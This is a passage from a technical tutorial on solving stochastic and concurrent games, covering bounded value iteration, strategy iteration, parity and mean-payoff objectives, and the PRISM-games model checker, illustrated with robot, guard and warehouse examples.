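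Listing the strategies works only for tiny games. With 100 coalition states and two actions at each, there are 2¹⁰⁰ strategies. Solving the equations avoids listing them, but the equations for the robot have more than one solution. They hold whenever V(s0) and V(c) are equal and their shared value is from 0.7 to 0.9.

### Estimates from below and from above

Value iteration starts with a guess for each state, usually 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, and repeatedly replaces it with the right-hand side of the state's equation. After n rounds, the estimate for a state is the probability with which the coalition can guarantee reaching the goal within n moves. The estimates therefore never fall, and they approach the value from below. *Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (Kelmendi, Krämer and colleagues, 2018) states the corresponding fact that the value is the least solution of the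 equations.

The estimates can also start at 1 everywhere except at states from which the goal cannot be reached, where they start at 0. These upper estimates never rise and never drop below the value. The table shows both computations for the robot, with the estimate for s0 first and the one for c second. The last column includes a correction to the upper estimates.

| Round | From below | From above | From above, capped |
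|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1 | 0.7, 0 | 1, 0.9 | 0.7, 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.7, 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.7, 0.7 |

Without the correction, the upper estimates for s0 and c stay at 0.9. The two states form a loop, and each estimate stays at 0.9 only because the other does. The equations only require each state's estimate to agree with those of the neighbouring states, so they do not account for plays that go round the loop forever and never reach the goal.

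The value is 0.9 if the robot only has to avoid breaking down, G ¬broken. The equations for s0 and c are the same as before, but a play that goes round forever now counts as a success. The robot can always take the corridor, and the opponent can do no better than open the door. For safety requirements like this one, the value is the greatest solution of the equations.

An upper estimate matters because the lower estimate alone doesn't show how far it still has to rise. Consider a state where each move takes the robot to the goal with probability 0.0001, breaks it with probability 0.0001 and otherwise leaves it where it is. The robot reaches the goal with probability 1/2, but the lower estimate after one round is 0.0001. A program that stops when the estimates change by less than 0.001 would stop and report 0.0001. Kelmendi and colleagues note that the tools of the time used this kind of test,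 so the tools' results could be arbitrarily wrong. The upper estimate after one round is 0.9999, which shows that the computation has barely begun. It takes about 34,500 rounds to bring the two estimates within 0.001 of each other.

Before 2018, the only way to get a guarantee from value iteration on these games was to run it for a fixed number of iterations and then round the result to the nearest possible value. The number of iterations is exponential in the size of the game, which makes the method impractical even for small games.

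### Capping the upper estimate

Bounded value iteration computes lower and upper estimates of the value and stops when they differ by less than a chosen precision ε at the starting state. The algorithm has to handle loops, because they can keep the upper estimates from converging to the value.

The relevant loops are end components, which are sets of states, with some of their actions, in which the two sides together could keep the play forever and move between any two states. In the example, s0 and c form one, with the actions "corridor" and "send back". The opponent can always choose to stay inside. The coalition then either stays too and never reaches the goal, or leaves by one of its own exits. So no state in the component can be worth more than the coalition's best exit. The robot's only exit is the stairs, so the algorithm lowers both upper estimates to 0.7. The estimates for s0 then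 agree after one round.

If only one side makes choices, a simpler solution is to merge each end component into a single state before starting, because all its states have the same value. This fails in games with two sides, where those values can differ. Suppose the opponent directs the robot from a junction into room A or room B. The robot can leave room A by an exit worth 0.4 and room B by an exit worth 0.6, or return to the junction from either. The opponent always chooses room A, so the junction and room A are worth 0.4 and room B is worth 0.6. A single cap of 0.6 for all three is correct, but the upper estimates for the junction and room A then stay at 0.6 and never fall to 0.4.

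These two states form a smaller end component, whose best exit is worth 0.4. To find this component, the algorithm must know that room A is worse for the robot than room B, which depends on the values it is trying to compute, so it uses its current lower estimates. In each round it sets aside the opponent actions that appear to give the robot too high a value, finds the end components that remain, and caps the value of each at that of its best exit. It never merges states permanently, because the estimates may still be wrong. If the two exits have exactly the same value, the estimates may approach it without ever settling how the exits compare.

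The pair of bounds also lets the algorithm skip parts of the game. Kelmendi and colleagues describe a variant that simulates plays and updates only the states it visits. Unvisited states keep the bounds 0 and 1, so the final interval is still correct. In their experiments, the extra computation needed for guaranteed bounds was either negligible or offset by this variant.

### Reading off a strategy

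Even with the correct values, a strategy that always chooses an action attaining the maximum can fail. At s0, the stairs are worth 0.7, and so is the corridor, because c has value 0.7. But a robot that always takes the corridor reaches the goal with probability 0 if the opponent always sends it back. Taking the corridor preserves the robot's chances only if it later takes the stairs.

The same problem arose without chance, when a robot could stay among winning states forever and never arrive. The repair is similar as well. Among the actions that attain the maximum, the coalition needs one that makes progress towards the goal. To find such actions, one starts with the goal and adds states in rounds:

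- A coalition state joins if one of its best actions has a positive probability of leading to a state that has already joined.
- An opponent state joins if all of its best actions do.

Every state with a positive value eventually joins, and each coalition state records the action that let it join. In the example, s0 joins first because of the stairs, so it records the stairs, and c joins after it.

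This works whether or not the opponent sticks to its best actions. If it does, the play has some chance of moving closer to the goal from every state, so the play cannot circle forever among states with a positive value. If the opponent chooses any other action, it raises the coalition's chances. The coalition therefore reaches the goal with at least the probability given by the value.

A program can get the same result while it computes the lower estimates. It records an action at a coalition state only when that action strictly raises the state's estimate. At s0 the stairs raise the estimate from 0 to 0.7 in the first round. The corridor's value later reaches 0.7 but never exceeds it, so the program keeps the stairs. If the program stops early, the recorded strategy still guarantees at least the current lower estimate. For the opponent, any action that attains the minimum is optimal, because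 the opponent benefits if play circles forever.

### Expected cost and long-run average

For an expected cost, the equations have an extra term for the cost of the current state, and the coalition usually minimises while the opponent maximises. If each visit to s0 or c again takes one minute, the expected times until the trip is over satisfy

T(s0) = 1 + min(0, T(c)), T(c) = 1 + max(0, T(s0)).

The 0 in each equation is the remaining time once the trip is over. The solution is T(s0) = 1 and T(c) = 2, so the robot takes the stairs, and an opponent at c would send it back to add another minute. This solution is unique because each pass around the loop takes time.

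Loops that use no energy cause the same difficulty as before. Suppose the stairs use 5 units of energy, the open door uses 2, and going down the corridor and back uses none. Then E(s0) = min(5, E(c)) and E(c) = max(2, E(s0)), and any common value from 2 to 5 is a solution. The right one depends on how the user counts a trip that never ends. If such a trip counts as the energy actually used, the robot can keep taking the corridor, and the opponent does best by opening the door, so the value is 2. If it counts as infinite, the robot has to take the stairs, and the value is 5. For the third convention, which counts it as zero, Kwiatkowska and colleagues run value iteration twice, to compute an upper and a lower bound.

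The role of loops is clearest with long-run averages. Let the goal give 1 point per step forever and the broken state 0, so that the stairs are worth 0.7 on average and the open door 0.9. Let s0 and c both give w points per step. If w is 0, the robot should leave the loop by the stairs, and the value is 0.7. If w is 0.8, the robot does better by staying than by taking the stairs, and the opponent does better by staying than by opening the door, so the value is 0.8. If w is 1, the opponent opens the door, and the value is 0.9. The equations allow any value from 0.7 to 0.9, and the reward in the loop determines which is correct.

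*Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Weininger, 2023) gives the first stopping rules for expected total cost and long-run average in these games. The rules are based on this comparison between the value of staying and the value of leaving. Staying is always worth 0 when the objective is to reach a goal, but for the other objectives the algorithm has to compute its value. Long-run averages also need new estimates from above and below, because ordinary value iteration oscillates around the value instead of approaching it from one direction. Memoryless deterministic strategies suffice for long-run averages too.

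### Strategy iteration and quadratic programming

Strategy iteration starts with any memoryless strategy for the coalition and computes the opponent's best reply, which is a single-player optimisation problem. It then switches the coalition's action in states where another action would be strictly better, given the values just computed. It repeats these steps until no such states remain, at which point the strategy is optimal.

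Suppose the robot's initial strategy is always to take the corridor. The opponent's best reply is always to send it back, so s0 and c both have value 0. Taking the stairs has value 0.7, so the robot switches. Both states now have value 0.7 and the corridor is no better than the stairs, so the algorithm stops. The robot avoids the earlier trap because it switches only for a strict improvement.

There are finitely many memoryless strategies and each switch improves on the last one, so the algorithm always ends, though it may take exponentially many rounds. Its answer is exact, so it can determine whether the coalition can guarantee a probability of at least q even when the value is exactly q. In that case, the bounds of value iteration may approach q forever without answering the question. The intermediate results of strategy iteration give only a lower bound, but the stopping rule of Křetínský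 and colleagues also provides an upper bound. The algorithm can improve only one side's strategy in this way, because it may cycle without ending if it alternately improves both.

Quadratic programming treats the values as unknowns in a single optimisation problem. The constraints say that a coalition state is worth at least as much as each of its actions, and an opponent state at most as much. For the robot, with x for s0 and y for c, they are x ≥ 0.7, x ≥ y, y ≤ 0.9 and y ≤ x. The program then minimises

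(x − 0.7)(x − y) + (0.9 − y)(x − y).

Each product is zero exactly when the state's value equals that of one of its two actions, as the maximum or minimum requires. The sum here is zero whenever x = y, so the program again allows every value from 0.7 to 0.9 unless the loop is removed first. If only one side made choices, a linear program would be enough, because minimising the sum of the values would lower each one to the correct maximum, but with two sides some values need to be lowered and others raised.

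Křetínský and colleagues report that quadratic programming is impractical for games with current methods, and that value iteration and strategy iteration perform about equally well on them. On single-player problems, value iteration is faster. PRISM-games, the tool for checking rPATL properties, uses value iteration by default.

### LTL requirements

For an LTL requirement, one combines the game with a deterministic parity automaton, as in games without chance. The result is a stochastic parity game, in which the coalition maximises the probability that the largest number seen infinitely often is even. Memoryless deterministic strategies still suffice in this combined game.

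Suppose the robot must either reach the goal or be turned back at c infinitely often, F goal ∨ G F c. This is reasonable if the robot should not be blamed for a closed door. Numbering c and the goal 2, and s0 and the broken state 1, expresses this requirement without a separate automaton. A play that goes round the loop forever now wins, because 2 is the largest number that recurs. The opponent therefore has to open the door, and the value is 0.9. If c is numbered 1 instead, the requirement is just to reach the goal, and the value is 0.7.

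A larger game can contain both loops that the coalition wins and loops that the opponent wins. The value can then lie strictly between the least and greatest solutions of the equations, so neither iteration from below nor iteration from above converges to it.

Berthon, Katoen and Zhou (2025), in *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games*, turn the problem back into one of reaching a goal. Whenever a play enters a state, it now has a small chance of ending there and then. If the state's number is even, the coalition wins, and if it is odd, the coalition loses. Numbers that take precedence have a much larger chance of ending the play than the others. In a loop where 2 and 1 both recur, the play therefore almost always ends at a 2, and the coalition wins, as it should. (The paper lets the smallest recurring number decide instead of the largest, which is only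 a matter of numbering.)

The chances must be small enough for a play to reach its final loop before it ends, and for a worse strategy never to look better than an optimal one. Berthon and colleagues prove that such chances exist. If a game has n states and its probabilities are fractions with denominators of at most M, then the winning probabilities of two pairs of strategies are either equal or more than 1/((n!)² M^(2n²)) apart. They choose the chances so that the distortion of the probabilities stays below this gap. Every optimal strategy in the new game is then also optimal in the original game, where one can compute its exact winning probability.

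The robot's game has six states, counting each of the two chance moves as a state. For a game of this size, the formula from the proof gives a chance of about 10⁻⁸⁵ for the number with the highest precedence and about 10⁻¹⁷⁰ for the next. Writing such numbers down takes only a polynomial number of digits, so the reduction is efficient in theory. But value iteration is slow when a play ends with such a tiny probability at each step. Berthon and colleagues report no experiments and consider the reduction unlikely to be useful for solving these games in practice.

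Phalakarn and Hasuo (2026), in *Value Iteration for Stochastic Parity Games*, leave the game as it is and extend bounded value iteration to it. In each round the algorithm updates the two estimates as usual, and then does the following:

1. It keeps only the actions that currently look best, judging the coalition's actions by the upper estimates and the opponent's by the lower ones.
2. In this smaller game it finds the states from which one side wins with probability 1, using a recursive method like the one for parity games without chance.
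3. Among these states it looks for end components that the play cannot leave in the smaller game. If the opponent wins by staying in one, the coalition has to leave, so the algorithm lowers the upper estimates to the coalition's best exit. If the coalition wins by staying, the opponent has to leave, so the algorithm raises the lower estimates to the exit that is best for the opponent.

In the robot's game, the algorithm finds in the first round that the goal is worth 1 and the broken state 0. In the second round, the best-looking actions are "corridor" at s0 and "send back" at c, which form a loop. If c has number 1, the opponent wins this loop, and the upper estimates drop to 0.7, the value of the stairs. If c has number 2, the coalition wins it, and the lower estimates rise to 0.9, the value of the open door.

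The proof that the two estimates always meet is by contradiction. If they settled at different values, there would be a set of states where the gap between them is largest. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so every best-looking action from these states would lead only to states with the same gap. The play could then stay among these states forever, and they would contain an end component that one side wins. But the algorithm would have changed one of the estimates there, so the estimates could not have settled.

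Phalakarn and Hasuo report no experiments either, so it remains open whether their method is faster than the existing ones, all of which use strategy iteration. They have reason to expect that it is, because Hahn and colleagues implemented strategy iteration for stochastic parity games in a tool called EPMC in 2017 and found that it spent more than half of its time computing the opponent's best replies. The new method avoids that step but has to solve a parity game with probability 1 in every round, and nobody has yet published measurements of how long this takes.

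### Using PRISM-games

A user of PRISM-games writes a model and a property as text. The format, which PRISM's *Modelling Language* describes, consists of variables and commands. The robot's game takes a few lines:

```
smg
player robot [stairs], [corridor] endplayer
player opponent [open], [back] endplayer

module trip
  s : [0..3] init 0;  // 0: s0, 1: c, 2: goal, 3: broken
  [stairs]   s=0 -> 0.7 : (s'=2) + 0.3 : (s'=3);
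  [corridor] s=0 -> (s'=1);
  [open]     s=1 -> 0.9 : (s'=2) + 0.1 : (s'=3);
  [back]     s=1 -> (s'=0);
  [] s>=2 -> true;
endmodule

rewards "time"
  s<=1 : 1;
endrewards
```

The keyword "smg" stands for stochastic multi-player game. Each command gives an action, the condition under which it is available, and the possible new values of the variables with their probabilities. The player blocks assign actions to players. If two players have actions in the same state, the tool reports an error, because the game would not be turn-based.

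In a larger model, each robot has its own module, and the tool combines the modules. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give an example with three robots on a grid of six locations, where an extra module tracks whose turn it is. The robots move in turn, which is a simplification if real robots move at the same time.

The property is an rPATL formula or a query. The query

```
<<robot>> Pmax=? [ F s=2 ]
```

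returns 0.7, the value of s0. With a threshold in place of "max=?", the tool answers true or false. The query `<<robot>> R{"time"}min=? [ F s>=2 ]` asks for the lowest expected time that the robot can guarantee, which is 1 minute.

To answer a query, the tool runs value iteration on the two-player coalition game. It checks nested coalition formulas from the inside out, as for ATL. In one example from Kwiatkowska and colleagues, the query is whether robot 1 can keep the probability of reaching certain states below 0.01, namely those from which robot 3 cannot guarantee its own safety with probability 0.95. The tool first finds the states from which robot 3 has that guarantee, then solves a game for robot 1 with the remaining states as the target.

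The tool returns a strategy along with the number. For reaching a goal and for expected cost, the strategy is memoryless and deterministic, so it is a list with one action per coalition state. For a deadline, it also includes memory. The user can step through the strategy in a simulator or save it to a file. The tool can also apply the strategy to the model and check further properties of the result, for example how long a robot takes on average when its strategy maximises the probability of arriving.

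The 2017 version handled games of up to about six million states, but its support for LTL was still in development. It stopped value iteration when a convergence test was met, so its results were approximate. In 2024, Meggendorfer and Weininger extended another program, the Partial Exploration Tool, to stochastic games. It computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds.

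## What changes when all agents move at the same time?

In a turn-based game, each agent chooses after seeing what the others have done. Two cars that reach a junction together cannot do this, and neither can two computers that start sending on the same radio channel at the same time. A concurrent game, in which all agents choose at once, models such cases better.

### Why the robot should toss a coin

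A robot has to pass through one of two doors, and a guard can watch only one of them. The robot and the guard choose at the same moment. The table shows the probability that the robot gets through.

| | Guard watches left | Guard watches right |
|---|---|---|
| Robot goes left | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Robot goes right | 0.8 | 0.1 |

If the robot commits to one door, the guard may be watching that door, so going left guarantees only a 0.2 probability of getting through, and going right only 0.1. If the robot tosses a fair coin, it gets through with probability (0.2 + 0.8)/2 = 0.5 when the guard watches left and (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5 when the guard watches right. The guard may know about the coin but has to choose before seeing how it lands.

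A turn-based model would misrepresent this situation. If the robot could see the guard's choice first, it would take the other door. The guard's best choice would then be to watch the left door, and the robot would get through with probability 0.8. If the guard could see the robot's choice first, that probability would be 0.2.

### The linear program

The door problem is a matrix game, in which two sides choose once, at the same time, and a table lists the payoffs. Let x_L and x_R be the probabilities with which the robot goes left and right, and let v be the probability of success that it can guarantee. The best mixture solves this linear program:

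maximise v subject to

- 0.2·x_L + 0.8·x_R ≥ v (the guard watches left)
- 0.9·x_L + 0.1·x_R ≥ v (the guard watches right)
- x_L + x_R = 1, x_L ≥ 0, x_R ≥ 0.

One constraint for each of the guard's actions is enough, because a guard who randomises only averages the two left-hand sides. As x_L grows from 0 to 1, the first left-hand side falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and the second rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The smaller of the two is largest at x_L = 1/2, where both equal 0.5.

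The guard solves a corresponding linear program that minimises the robot's best chance. It does this by watching the left door with probability 4/7, which holds the robot's chance to 0.5 whichever door it takes. Since the robot's mixture guarantees it at least 0.5, the value of the game is exactly 0.5. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that the two programs always have the same optimal value, so every matrix game has a value if both sides may randomise.

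### One matrix game per state and step

Value iteration extends this to games with many states. In a concurrent game, each round sets up a matrix game at every state and solves it. The entry for the coalition's action a and the opponents' action b is the expected value of the next state,

Z(a, b) = Σₜ δ(s, a, b, t) · V(t),

and the new estimate for s is the value of the matrix Z. If only one side has a choice at s, the matrix has a single row or column, and its value is the familiar maximum or minimum.

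Suppose that a guard who meets the robot at the left door always sends it back to try again. The entry 0.2 then becomes V, the value of the starting state, and the other three entries stay the same. Starting from V = 0, successive estimates of V are 0.45, 0.587, 0.653 and so on, approaching 0.8. The robot's best probability of going left also rises, from 0.44 in the first iteration to 0.61 in the second and 0.69 in the third, and approaches 7/8.

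A robot that goes left with probability 7/8 at every attempt guarantees a success probability of 0.8. If the guard always watches left, the robot tries again each time it goes left, and once it goes right it succeeds with probability 0.8. If the guard always watches right, the robot succeeds with probability 7/8 · 0.9 + 1/8 · 0.1 = 0.8. We only need to check these two replies, because a guard facing a fixed memoryless strategy has a best reply that is memoryless and deterministic.

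The mixtures from the early rounds are optimal when the robot has a deadline. It should go left with probability 0.61 when two attempts remain and 0.44 when one remains, because being sent back is worth less when there is less time left.

Values in concurrent games can be irrational even if every number in the model is a simple fraction. Suppose the guard at the left door sends the robot back only half the time and otherwise stops it for good, so the entry is V/2. The value is then 1.65 − 0.15·√57, or about 0.5175. In turn-based games the probability of reaching a goal is always rational, because once both sides have fixed their optimal actions, it is the solution to a system of linear equations.

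### Checking rPATL

*Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) uses this method to check rPATL on concurrent games. As in turn-based games, the algorithm evaluates a formula starting with its smallest parts and merges each coalition into one player. The matrix at a state therefore has a row for every joint action of the coalition and a column for every joint action of the opponents. For example, a coalition of three agents with four actions each produces 64 rows.

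For a formula about the next step, the algorithm solves one matrix game per state. With a deadline of k steps, it does this for k rounds, and the strategy has a separate distribution over actions for each state and number of remaining steps. Without a deadline, it repeats the rounds until the estimates hardly change, and the last round gives a memoryless randomised strategy.

The merged player draws a joint action at random, so the guarantee holds only if the real agents share a source of randomness that the opponents cannot see, as the two robots at the sliding door do with their shared coin.

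### When neither side can enforce its goal

Without randomisation, neither player may be able to guarantee their goal. Suppose the robot and the guard at the original two doors must both play deterministically. The robot can guarantee no more than a 0.2 probability of getting through. The guard can hold that probability to 0.8 by watching the left door, but no lower. So the robot cannot ensure a probability of at least 0.5, and the guard cannot ensure that it stays below 0.5. In a turn-based game, one of the two could always ensure their goal.

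ATL strategies are deterministic, so when agents move at the same time, a coalition may be unable to enforce F p even though the other agents cannot enforce G ¬p. The states outside the opponents' attractor to a hazard are then not all safe, because at some of them neither side can force the outcome. So the algorithm has to compute the safe states directly, as a greatest fixed point.

When players can choose at random, the two sides' values become equal. In the example from Alur and colleagues, two players each choose 1 or 2. Suppose they repeat the round until their choices match. If player 1 tosses a fair coin each time, the choices match within n rounds with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so they eventually match with probability 1. More generally, a 1998 theorem by Donald Martin implies that the highest probability one coalition can guarantee equals the lowest probability its opponents can hold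 it to, though one side may only be able to get arbitrarily close to that value.

### Values that no strategy attains

A game that goes back to de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman's work on concurrent reachability shows how this happens. A person wants to get home without getting wet, and an opponent has a single snowball. In each round the person hides or runs, and the opponent throws or waits.

| | Opponent throws | Opponent waits |
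|---|---|---|
| Person runs | wet | home |
| Person hides | home, because the snowball is gone | next round |

The person can win with probability at least 1 − ε, for any ε > 0, by running with probability ε in every round and hiding otherwise. If the opponent throws in round n, the snowball hits only if the person hid in every earlier round and runs in round n, which has probability ε(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ ε. If the opponent never throws, the person eventually runs and gets home.

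No strategy guarantees a win with probability 1. A person who never runs stays in hiding forever if the opponent waits forever. Any other strategy has a first round in which the person may run, and the opponent can wait until that round and throw. The person can therefore only approach the game's value, which is 1. Getting closer to 1 also takes longer. With ε = 0.01, the person needs 100 rounds on average to get home if the opponent keeps waiting.

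This creates a small mismatch in rPATL. By definition, ⟨⟨person⟩⟩P≥1[F home] is false at the start, because no strategy gives probability 1. The algorithm of Kwiatkowska and colleagues returns true, because it compares the value, 1, with the threshold, also 1. The two answers can differ only when the threshold equals the value.

Near-optimal strategies can also require extremely small probabilities. In the snowball game, the smallest probability is about the size of the loss the person will accept. In larger games it can be far smaller. According to *Strategy Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games with Safety and Reachability Objectives* (2015), either side may need a probability whose inverse is doubly exponential. Writing down a probability of 1/2^(2ⁿ) takes about 2ⁿ binary digits, or about a trillion for n = 40.

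*The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Asadi and Chatterjee, 2026) notes that when one side wants to reach a goal, memoryless strategies are still enough to get arbitrarily close to the value, and the opposing side has an optimal memoryless strategy. For long-run averages, near-optimal strategies may need infinite memory.

### Knowing when to stop

In the snowball game, the estimate after n rounds of value iteration is n/(n + 1), and the corresponding strategy is to run with probability 1/(n + 1). A program that stops once the estimate changes by less than 0.001 stops after 32 rounds and reports 0.970, although the value is 1. The strategy it returns guarantees 0.970, but the program has no bound on how much better another strategy might do.

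An upper estimate would show this, as it does in turn-based games, but loops again prevent the upper estimates from converging. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger, 2025) illustrates the problem with a slippery version of the snowball game. If the person runs while the opponent waits, the person now gets home, falls and gets wet, or does not move, each with probability 1/3. The value of the game is 0.5. The lower estimates rise towards it, from 0 to 0.25 to 0.36 and so on, but the upper estimate stays at 1. Hiding leads either home or to the next round, so hiding appears to be worth 1 as long as the next round has an estimate of 1.

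In turn-based games, the remedy is to cap the upper estimate at the value of the best exit from the loop. Here there is no best exit, because the person leaves the loop only by running with some positive probability, and when the upper estimate is 1, a smaller probability always looks better than a larger one. Grobelna and colleagues therefore compare two sets of mixed strategies, those that leave with positive probability whatever the opponent does and those that an opponent can trap, and lower the estimate when only strategies of the second kind support it. Their method is the first with a valid stopping rule for concurrent games. One earlier proposal sometimes produced upper estimates below the true value, and another failed to converge on games with loops. In the worst case the new method still needs a number of rounds that is doubly exponential in the number of states, but it can stop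 early if the two estimates meet sooner.

### PRISM-games 3.0

PRISM-games 3.0, released in 2020, was the first version to handle concurrent stochastic games. Santos developed it as part of his doctoral thesis, *Automatic Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Zero-sum and Equilibria Properties* (2020), which also covers equilibria between agents whose goals are not opposed. Each player controls one or more modules and has its own action names. A command can list actions from different players, so the effect of the robot's move can depend on the guard's. The tool solves the matrix games with a linear programming library and uses the simple stopping test, so its answers are exact for properties with a deadline but have no error bound for other properties.

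Kwiatkowska and colleagues timed the tool on several models. In the Aloha model, three users send packets over a shared channel, and a user whose packet fails waits a random number of time slots before trying again. Two of the users form the coalition. In the investor model, one investor maximises profit against a second investor and a market that can bar either investor from investing. In the network model, a user tries to obtain services from three providers without paying, and the providers share information about the user's record. The table lists the largest instance of each model.

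| Model and question | States | Average choices (coalition, opponents) | Rounds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aloha, probability of sending by a deadline | 2,237,981 | 1.01, 1.00 | 23 | 45 seconds |
| Aloha, expected time to send | 3,334,681 | 1.01, 1.00 | 641 | 69 minutes |
| Investors over 48 months, expected profit | 1,972,773 | 1.74, 1.29 | 195 | 53 minutes |
| Network, services obtained without paying | 714,849 | 2.60, 1.96 | 30 | 113 minutes |

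The number of choices affects running time more than the number of states. In the Aloha model, both sides have only one action in almost every state, and the second Aloha run took about 2 microseconds per state and round. The network model, with matrices of up to 16 by 8, took about 300 microseconds. When the players have real choices in almost every state, the tool can handle up to hundreds of thousands of states within two hours. Parker also notes that decision diagrams, which compress large models and help with turn-based games, suit simple arithmetic on many states at once, and it is unclear how to combine them with linear programming. Research has meanwhile moved on to richer models, and *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) allows for uncertain transition probabilities.

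The investor model also shows that the order of moves can matter. The two investors make less profit if they cash in during the same month. In a turn-based version, the second investor can see the first one's decision and copy it. The first investor's best strategy over three months is then to invest at once, when the market is not yet allowed to bar anyone, for an expected profit of 3.75. When everyone decides simultaneously, the second investor can no longer be sure of choosing the same month, and the first can guarantee about 4.33. To do so, it invests in the first month with probability 0.49. If it does not invest then, it invests in the second month with a probability of at least 0.95 and otherwise in the third.

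In the network model, the turn-based version errs in the other direction, underestimating the providers' possible losses. It makes the user finish dealing with one provider before approaching the next, which gives the providers time to warn one another. With simultaneous moves, the user can request several services at once and obtain more of them without paying.

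## Can one strategy guarantee a task and a long-run average at once?

The two warehouse robots have to keep serving both loading bays, and their owner also wants each production line to score well on average. ATL\* can express the task, and a threshold on the mean payoff can express the performance. Even if the robots can guarantee each one separately, they may not be able to guarantee both at once, because a strategy that completes the task may not meet the threshold. The games and strategies below are deterministic except where the text introduces chance.

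### Averages and batteries

A mean-payoff objective requires the long-run average of the weights along a play to be at least some threshold v. Subtracting v from every weight reduces the problem to the case where the threshold is 0. An energy objective treats the weights as gains and losses of a limited resource, such as battery charge. The coalition starts with a credit c, and c plus the sum of the weights so far must never drop below 0. The coalition wins the energy game if some finite credit is enough.

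Whether a strategy guarantees a non-negative average, and whether it keeps a battery from running out, both depend on the cycles the opponents can reach. Once the coalition has fixed a finite-memory strategy, the possible plays are the paths through a finite graph. If the opponents can reach a cycle with a negative sum, they can repeat it forever, which makes the average negative and drains any battery. If they cannot, the running total falls by at most a bounded amount, so the average is at least 0 and a finite initial charge covers the temporary losses. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) note in *Fair Quantitative Games* that average games and battery games translate easily into each other, and that whichever side wins has a memoryless winning strategy.

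The connection can fail when plays do not come from a finite graph. A play that loses 1 unit at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, … and nothing in between has a long-run average of 0, but it eventually empties a battery of any size.

When the model restricts the opponent, a strategy can also guarantee a nonnegative long-run average even though no finite battery is large enough. Suppose a gatekeeper has to let a robot through eventually but may choose when, and the robot uses one unit of charge for each step it waits and none afterwards. The long-run average is 0 whatever the gatekeeper does, but any battery can run out, because the gatekeeper can always wait longer than the charge lasts. The gatekeeper has no strategy that defeats every battery either, because any particular delay is finite and some battery outlasts it. Anand and colleagues prove that energy games with this kind of fairness condition on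 the opponent are not determined in general. They convert mean-payoff games with the same condition, which are determined, into ordinary mean-payoff games on a graph that is only linearly larger.

### Two goals, separately and together

Najib gives a small example in which two achievable goals conflict even without an opponent. An agent can stay in a safe area, where it earns 0 points per step, or leave permanently and earn 1 point per step. It can enforce either G safe or an average of 1, but no strategy enforces both.

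In the warehouse, the conflict is a matter of degree. As before, a delivery earns its line 4 points. A blockage takes 1 point from each line and adds a step, and there is at most one blockage per delivery. After n deliveries and b blockages, the robots have taken about 2n + b steps. If k of the deliveries went to the left bay, the left line has 4k − b points. More blockages mean fewer points and more steps, so the worst case for both lines is b = n. This gives the following guarantees.

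| Robots' plan | Left line's average | Right line's average |
|---|---|---|
| always left | 1 | −1/3 |
| always right | −1/3 | 1 |
| alternate | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The robots can therefore guarantee an average of 1 to either line, but not to both. They cannot even guarantee both lines more than 1/3. If traffic blocks the aisle whenever it can, every delivery includes visits to the staging point, recovery and a bay. The two lines together gain at most 4 − 2 = 2 points over these three or more steps, so their averages add up to at most 2/3.

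A memoryless plan does much worse, because traffic can steer every delivery to the same bay. The other line then gets only penalties, and the best common average the plan can guarantee is −1/3. Alternating requires one bit of memory and raises this to 1/3.

Other plans send a fixed share of the deliveries to the left bay. A share of 3/4, for example, guarantees 2/3 to the left line and 0 to the right. The two guarantees of each plan add up to 2/3, and together these pairs form the problem's Pareto curve, where neither line's guarantee can be raised without lowering the other's. Every plan on the curve is equally good for an owner who only cares about the total, but alternating is best for one who cares about the worse-off line.

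### ATL\* with a threshold

Najib adds the threshold to the coalition modality. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩_Λ ψ holds at a state if the coalition C has a strategy such that every play satisfies both the LTL condition ψ and the constraint Λ, whatever the other agents do. Λ is a list of lower bounds on averages, all of which must hold. With Λ = (mp₁ ≥ 1/3 ∧ mp₂ ≥ 1/3), where mp₁ and mp₂ are the averages of the left and right lines, the formula

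⟨⟨robot1, robot2⟩⟩_Λ (G F left ∧ G F right)

is true at the staging point. It becomes false if one raises both bounds by any amount. An upper limit on a cost also fits this format, because one can negate the weights and ask for a lower bound.

The logic's nested formulas can be evaluated from the inside out, as in ATL\*, because a long-run average does not depend on any finite beginning of the play. What a coalition can guarantee from a state is therefore the same however the play got there. This would no longer hold if the system included a battery, since its remaining charge depends on the past.

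To decide ⟨⟨C⟩⟩_Λ ψ, the algorithm builds a two-player game in three steps:

1. It translates ψ into a deterministic parity automaton, as for ATL\*.
2. It makes the game turn-based. In each round the coalition picks a joint action, and then the opponents respond. As in ATL, going second gives them no advantage against a deterministic strategy.
3. It combines this game with the automaton, which advances once per round.

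The timing in step 3 matters because step 2 adds an extra state to every round. If the automaton also read the label of that extra state, X X p would refer to the next round instead of the one after it. The extra states don't change the averages because each weight occurs twice.

The result is a mean-payoff parity game, a parity game with weights on its states. The coalition wins a play if the parity condition holds and the averages meet their thresholds. *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (2011) describes the version with one weight as a single payoff, which is the average if the play satisfies the parity condition and −∞ otherwise. The opponent never needs memory in such a game, as the paper also proves, but the coalition may need a lot.

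### How much memory a threshold needs

Suppose a robot earns 1 point for every step at a work site and 0 for every step at its base. At each step it can stay or move, but it has to return to the base infinitely often. Without memory, its best strategy is to alternate between the two, which gives an average of 1/2. With m memory values, it can count up to m steps at the site before going back. If it stayed longer, some memory value would repeat at the site and it would never return, so its best average is m/(m + 1).

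An average of exactly 1 requires infinite memory. The robot can stay at the site for 2 steps, then 4, then 8 and so on, so its visits to the base become rarer but never stop. Najib uses this game to show that finite-memory strategies can enforce strictly more thresholds than memoryless ones, and that infinite-memory strategies can enforce strictly more than finite-memory ones.

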